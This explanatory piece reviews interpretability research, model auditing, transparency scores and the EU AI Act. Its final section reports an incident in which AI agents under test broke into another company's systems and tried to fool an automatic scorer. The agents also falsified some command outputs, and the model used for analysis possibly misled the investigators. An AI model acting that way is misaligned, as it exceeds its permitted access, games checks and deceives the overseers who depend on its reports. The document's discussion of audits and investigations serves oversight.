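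Wu and Barez tested whether the networks could guide a change to the model by adding sparse autoencoders to GPT-2 Small and removing gender-related features on 32 biased sentences. The average bias, measured in probability, started at 0.542. Changes guided by the best network for each sentence reduced it by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst. This supports their measure of quality, but even the best networks led to the removal of only about 12% of the bias.

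The main experiments in *Query Circuits* explain a model's answer to one wording of a question and don't compare rewordings that change the answer with rewordings that don't. Feldhus and colleagues came closer to that comparison when they studied the circuits of models that grade text, but they changed the answer format rather than the question.

### Finding a cause and repairing it

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tried to explain why rewording a question changes a model's answer and to prevent it. They studied MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. When they asked "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs) about one chest X-ray, the margin of "Yes" over "No" was 8.75. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?", the margin was −0.625, so the model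 answered "No".

They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the two hidden states after layer 17. Feature 3818 had a strength of 0 for the original question and 268 for the rewording. Subtracting that difference raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0 and restored the answer "Yes". By the formula above, this recovered 2.625 out of 9.375, or 28%. Patching ten other features recovered 8% on average.

The patching result shows that the feature can affect the answer, but the comparison with control features is less convincing than it looks. The researchers chose controls that hardly differed between the two questions, so patching them should have had little effect anyway. They also report the patch for only one pair of questions.

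Sadanandan and Behzadan's interpretation of the feature also has a problem. On another image, the feature was strongly active for questions about whether a condition was present and inactive for questions about ruling it out. But it was also inactive for "Is there pleural effusion?", which asks about presence. The researchers suggest that grammar may explain this exception, but that leaves the feature's meaning uncertain.

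The researchers made the repair with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains small additional tables of numbers. When they trained only for consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. They then added a penalty for wrong answers and trained on 500 pairs of questions, adapting only layers 15 to 19, around the feature they had found.

After the repair, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 test questions, and the average difference in margin fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. On chest X-rays from a Spanish collection, changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, so the repair partly carried over to new data.

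The researchers then tried the same training on other layers and measured the results on 355 validation questions.

| Layers trained | Average difference in margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

Training the early layers worked better than training the layers that the analysis had picked out. Sadanandan and Behzadan think this may be because training early layers prevents the difference between wordings from developing, while training later layers has to correct it afterwards. If so, finding where a difference becomes visible would be a poor way to choose which layers to train.

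This explanation fits Liu and Chu's finding that differences build up through the network, but the experiment gives it only modest support. Training any of the layer ranges eliminated changed answers on these validation questions, so the early range had an advantage only in the margins. The early range also covered eleven layers instead of five, though it used only slightly more trainable numbers. The study is still a reason not to assume that a successful explanation identifies the best repair.

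### Models that are interpretable by design

Some researchers think it would be better to avoid black boxes than to explain them afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a leading advocate of this view, traced it to her work on New York's power grid in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. A black-box model for finding weak points in the grid recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and helped her correct them. The simple models became more accurate than the black boxes.

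Rudin argues that simple models should often perform as well as complex ones when data are noisy, as they are for loans, criminal risk and many medical decisions. Suppose that, among applicants with identical records, 20% default for reasons that nobody recorded. No model can then be right about more than 80% of them. A complex model has little real structure left to find and may learn accidents of the training data. Rudin and her collaborators have proved that, under general conditions, simple models can match complex ones when there is enough noise.

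Rudin's second argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data equally well. She calls the collection of good models a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it often contains a simple model, so a developer may not have to give up accuracy to get one. It may also contain a model that meets a requirement such as fairness.

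The Rashomon effect also limits what attribution can show. One good model of loan defaults might depend heavily on income, while another uses length of employment and ignores income. An accurate explanation of the first model would show that it relies on income, but not that lenders need to know an applicant's income to predict defaults. Examining all the good models could show which variables every one of them needs.

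Rudin's argument is strong for the decisions she discusses, where a model uses a limited set of facts to predict a definite outcome. A bank that can get the same accuracy from a short formula has little reason to use a black box and then estimate Shapley values. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, which has to handle almost any question in almost any wording. No model designed to be interpretable appears to match a large language model at open-ended language. Language is noisy too, since many words could reasonably come next, but the huge amount of training text can support a much more complex model than a table of loan records can.

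Developers can still use a readable model for part of a system. X's feed does this in a limited way, since a formula with published coefficients combines predictions from a network that nobody can fully explain. A bank could use a simple formula to decide on loans and a language model only to extract the facts from an applicant's letter. Anyone could check the decision against the formula, but rewording the letter might still change the income the language model extracts.

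## What published documentation and outside access can show

A bank that uses a commercial model to read applicants' letters can see what it sends and what comes back. It usually can't see the model's weights or training data, and it may get only a summary of the chain of thought. People who use a chatbot see even less, because they usually can't read the system prompt either. This is the company's set of standing instructions to the model, which can set the length and tone of replies or restrict the subjects the model discusses. The company can change these instructions at any time. It can also replace the model and keep the same product name, and users may not be told.

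### A hidden change that looks like a wording effect

In an invented example, a tester asks a chatbot "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" 100 times on Monday, and it answers "Austin" 95 times. On Wednesday she asks "Which city is the capital of the state that Dallas is in?" 100 times, and it answers "Austin" 80 times. The gap is more than three times its standard error, so she rules out chance and concludes that the second wording is harder for the model.

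By Tuesday the company had added a hidden instruction to answer in as few words as possible. The model stopped writing "Dallas is in Texas" before its answer and made more mistakes, however the question was worded.

| Answers of "Austin" out of 100 | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 95 | 80 |
| New wording | 95 | 80 |

The tester saw only the top left and bottom right figures. Repeating each wording 100 times didn't help, because she ran one wording entirely before the change and the other entirely after it. An unannounced switch to a weaker model could have produced the same table. If she had used both wordings in random order on both days, each would have scored about 88 overall, and she would have noticed that the original wording did worse on Wednesday.

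Random order doesn't help when a hidden instruction affects some wordings and not others. Suppose the company tells its chatbot not to give diagnoses. "What is the diagnosis?" might get a refusal, while "What illness fits these symptoms?" gets an answer. The wording does change the reply, but a researcher who tests the same model without the instruction may find no difference between the two questions. Most of the rewording experiments described earlier tested models directly, so their figures may not hold for chat products.

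### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. For a language model, these are roughly access to a chat window, a programming interface that reports probabilities, the weights, and the company's internal records.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
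|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Does the product answer two wordings differently? | Is the model, a hidden instruction or a filter responsible? |
| Interface with probabilities | How narrow was the winning answer's lead? | Where in the network did the two wordings diverge? |
| Weights | Does replacing a hidden state restore the answer? | Did the training data contain this exam question? |
| Internal records | What did the company change on Tuesday? | What would the model do with a new prompt? |

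Access to internal records doesn't imply access to the weights, so an auditor could read every training document and still be unable to run the model.

Seeing a model's output probabilities makes unannounced changes to the model much easier to notice. Suppose an update lowers the logit margin of "Austin" over "Houston" from 3.0 to 2.6, which reduces the probability of "Austin" from 95.3% to 93.1%. Someone who could only count answers would need about 1,800 replies from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With access to the probabilities, they might need only one prompt before and one after, since rounding on the company's servers usually moves logits by much less than 0.4.

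A developer can't silently change a downloaded copy of a model's weights, but the copy rarely comes with the training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Some developers do release the data, including a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code.

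### The case against testing outputs alone

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read replies will miss too much. The auditor has to guess which prompts might cause trouble, and no finite number of tests can prove that a failure never happens. If a model passes 3,000 tests, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time. At that rate, a product that answers a million questions a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. The tests would be even weaker evidence about prompts of a different kind.

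Output testing also can't separate the model's behavior from that of the software around it. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for prompts that cause failures, or train the model a little further to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues also suggest a way to show that a model doesn't adjust its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model doesn't have the information it would need to adjust its answers. The argument is good in principle, but I doubt the test would often reassure anyone.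 A capable language model will almost certainly represent a political view that the user has just stated, so a classifier that fails to find it may just be a poor one.

The hopes in *Black-Box Access* (January 2024) for explaining models from the inside have held up less well than its case for attacks and retraining. It cites sparse autoencoders as an attempt at progress, but they later failed to beat simpler probes in the tests described in the previous section. Casper and colleagues also note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models came from attacks developed on open ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit of having a closed model's weights by working with open models instead.

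*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least output testing, which works on any model and shows how the system behaves in practice. Output tests alone established that rewording can change many individual answers while average accuracy hardly moves, and that a model's reasoning often leaves out the hint that changed its answer. They could not have shown that a model held capital cities it never produced when asked in list form, which Jang and colleagues found by swapping hidden states. A bank can use outputs alone to measure how often rewording a letter changes the income a model extracts from it, but needs more access to find out why.

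### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, measures how much developers reveal. Each company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition. It still seemed to be the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

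| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14.

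The 17-point fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek (which scored 32) and Alibaba (26) were new to the Index that year. Without them the average would have been about 49, so adding them explains roughly 8 points of the fall. Stanford CRFM also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

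The scores also reflect how much effort a company put into taking part. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 submitted a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. After the researchers sent companies their provisional scores, corrections and new disclosures raised the average by almost 10 points.

Several indicators cover what someone testing the effects of wording would want to know, including hidden instructions, the model's reasoning text, a log of changes and a policy on versions. But a company can earn the point for hidden instructions by publishing the default ones for a single product. The biggest gap is in training, where OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and other resources used to build a model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders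 can't check whether a high score came partly from memorised answers.

Publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about the rest. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released theirs, and all three scored in the bottom half.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for providers of general-purpose models, which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. Under Article 53, which has applied since 2 August 2025, a provider must:

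- keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation to cover a model's architecture and number of parameters, its training methods, the sources and selection of its data, the computing power used, and evaluation results. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation for regulators, or supply information to companies that build on their models, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027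 to comply.

Little of this reaches the public. The Act's list of required documentation doesn't mention a chatbot's hidden instructions. Providers must keep the documentation current, but this duty doesn't require them to tell users about each update. The tester in the example would therefore learn nothing from the documentation about what happened on Tuesday.

The Commission has had much stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts, and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a provider to fix a problem or restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide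 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In 2021, Google lobbied against access to code in the draft AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Article 92 allows both code access and input-output testing. Outsiders may never see much of what the Commission obtains, because the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. The same may be true of the evidence that regulators collect about feeds under the Digital Services Act.

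### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the visitors about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent to one another. The visitors also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

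The records helped to explain the agents' motives. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automatic scoring program worked so that they could fool it, and much less to steal the answers to their tasks. They also believed that the program would check their transcripts to see how they had got their results, although METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never set up such a check. Investigators would have struggled to discover that mistaken belief from the agents' actions alone. A chain of thought can leave out what caused a decision, but here the investigators could compare the reasoning with long plans that the agents discussed and carried out, which makes this reasoning better evidence than a short justification of a multiple-choice answer.

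Fuller records changed the investigators' understanding. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That selection would tend to exaggerate how much of the agents' activity concerned the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, was an agent's name.

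Internal records can also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the output of some of their own commands, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

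OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the period it covered, agreeing on seven questions with METR in advance, and keeping the right to remove non-public information from the published account. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes it. But METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

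The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down. This meant they could not change an agent's instructions and see whether it behaved differently, which is the most direct test of what caused its behaviour. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced that behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to examine the role of training, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

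This kind of access still depends on a company's consent. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators see roughly as much of its internal systems as its own risk staff can. OpenAI has disclosed six further incidents under a reporting system it describes as voluntary, since the industry has no common standard for disclosure.
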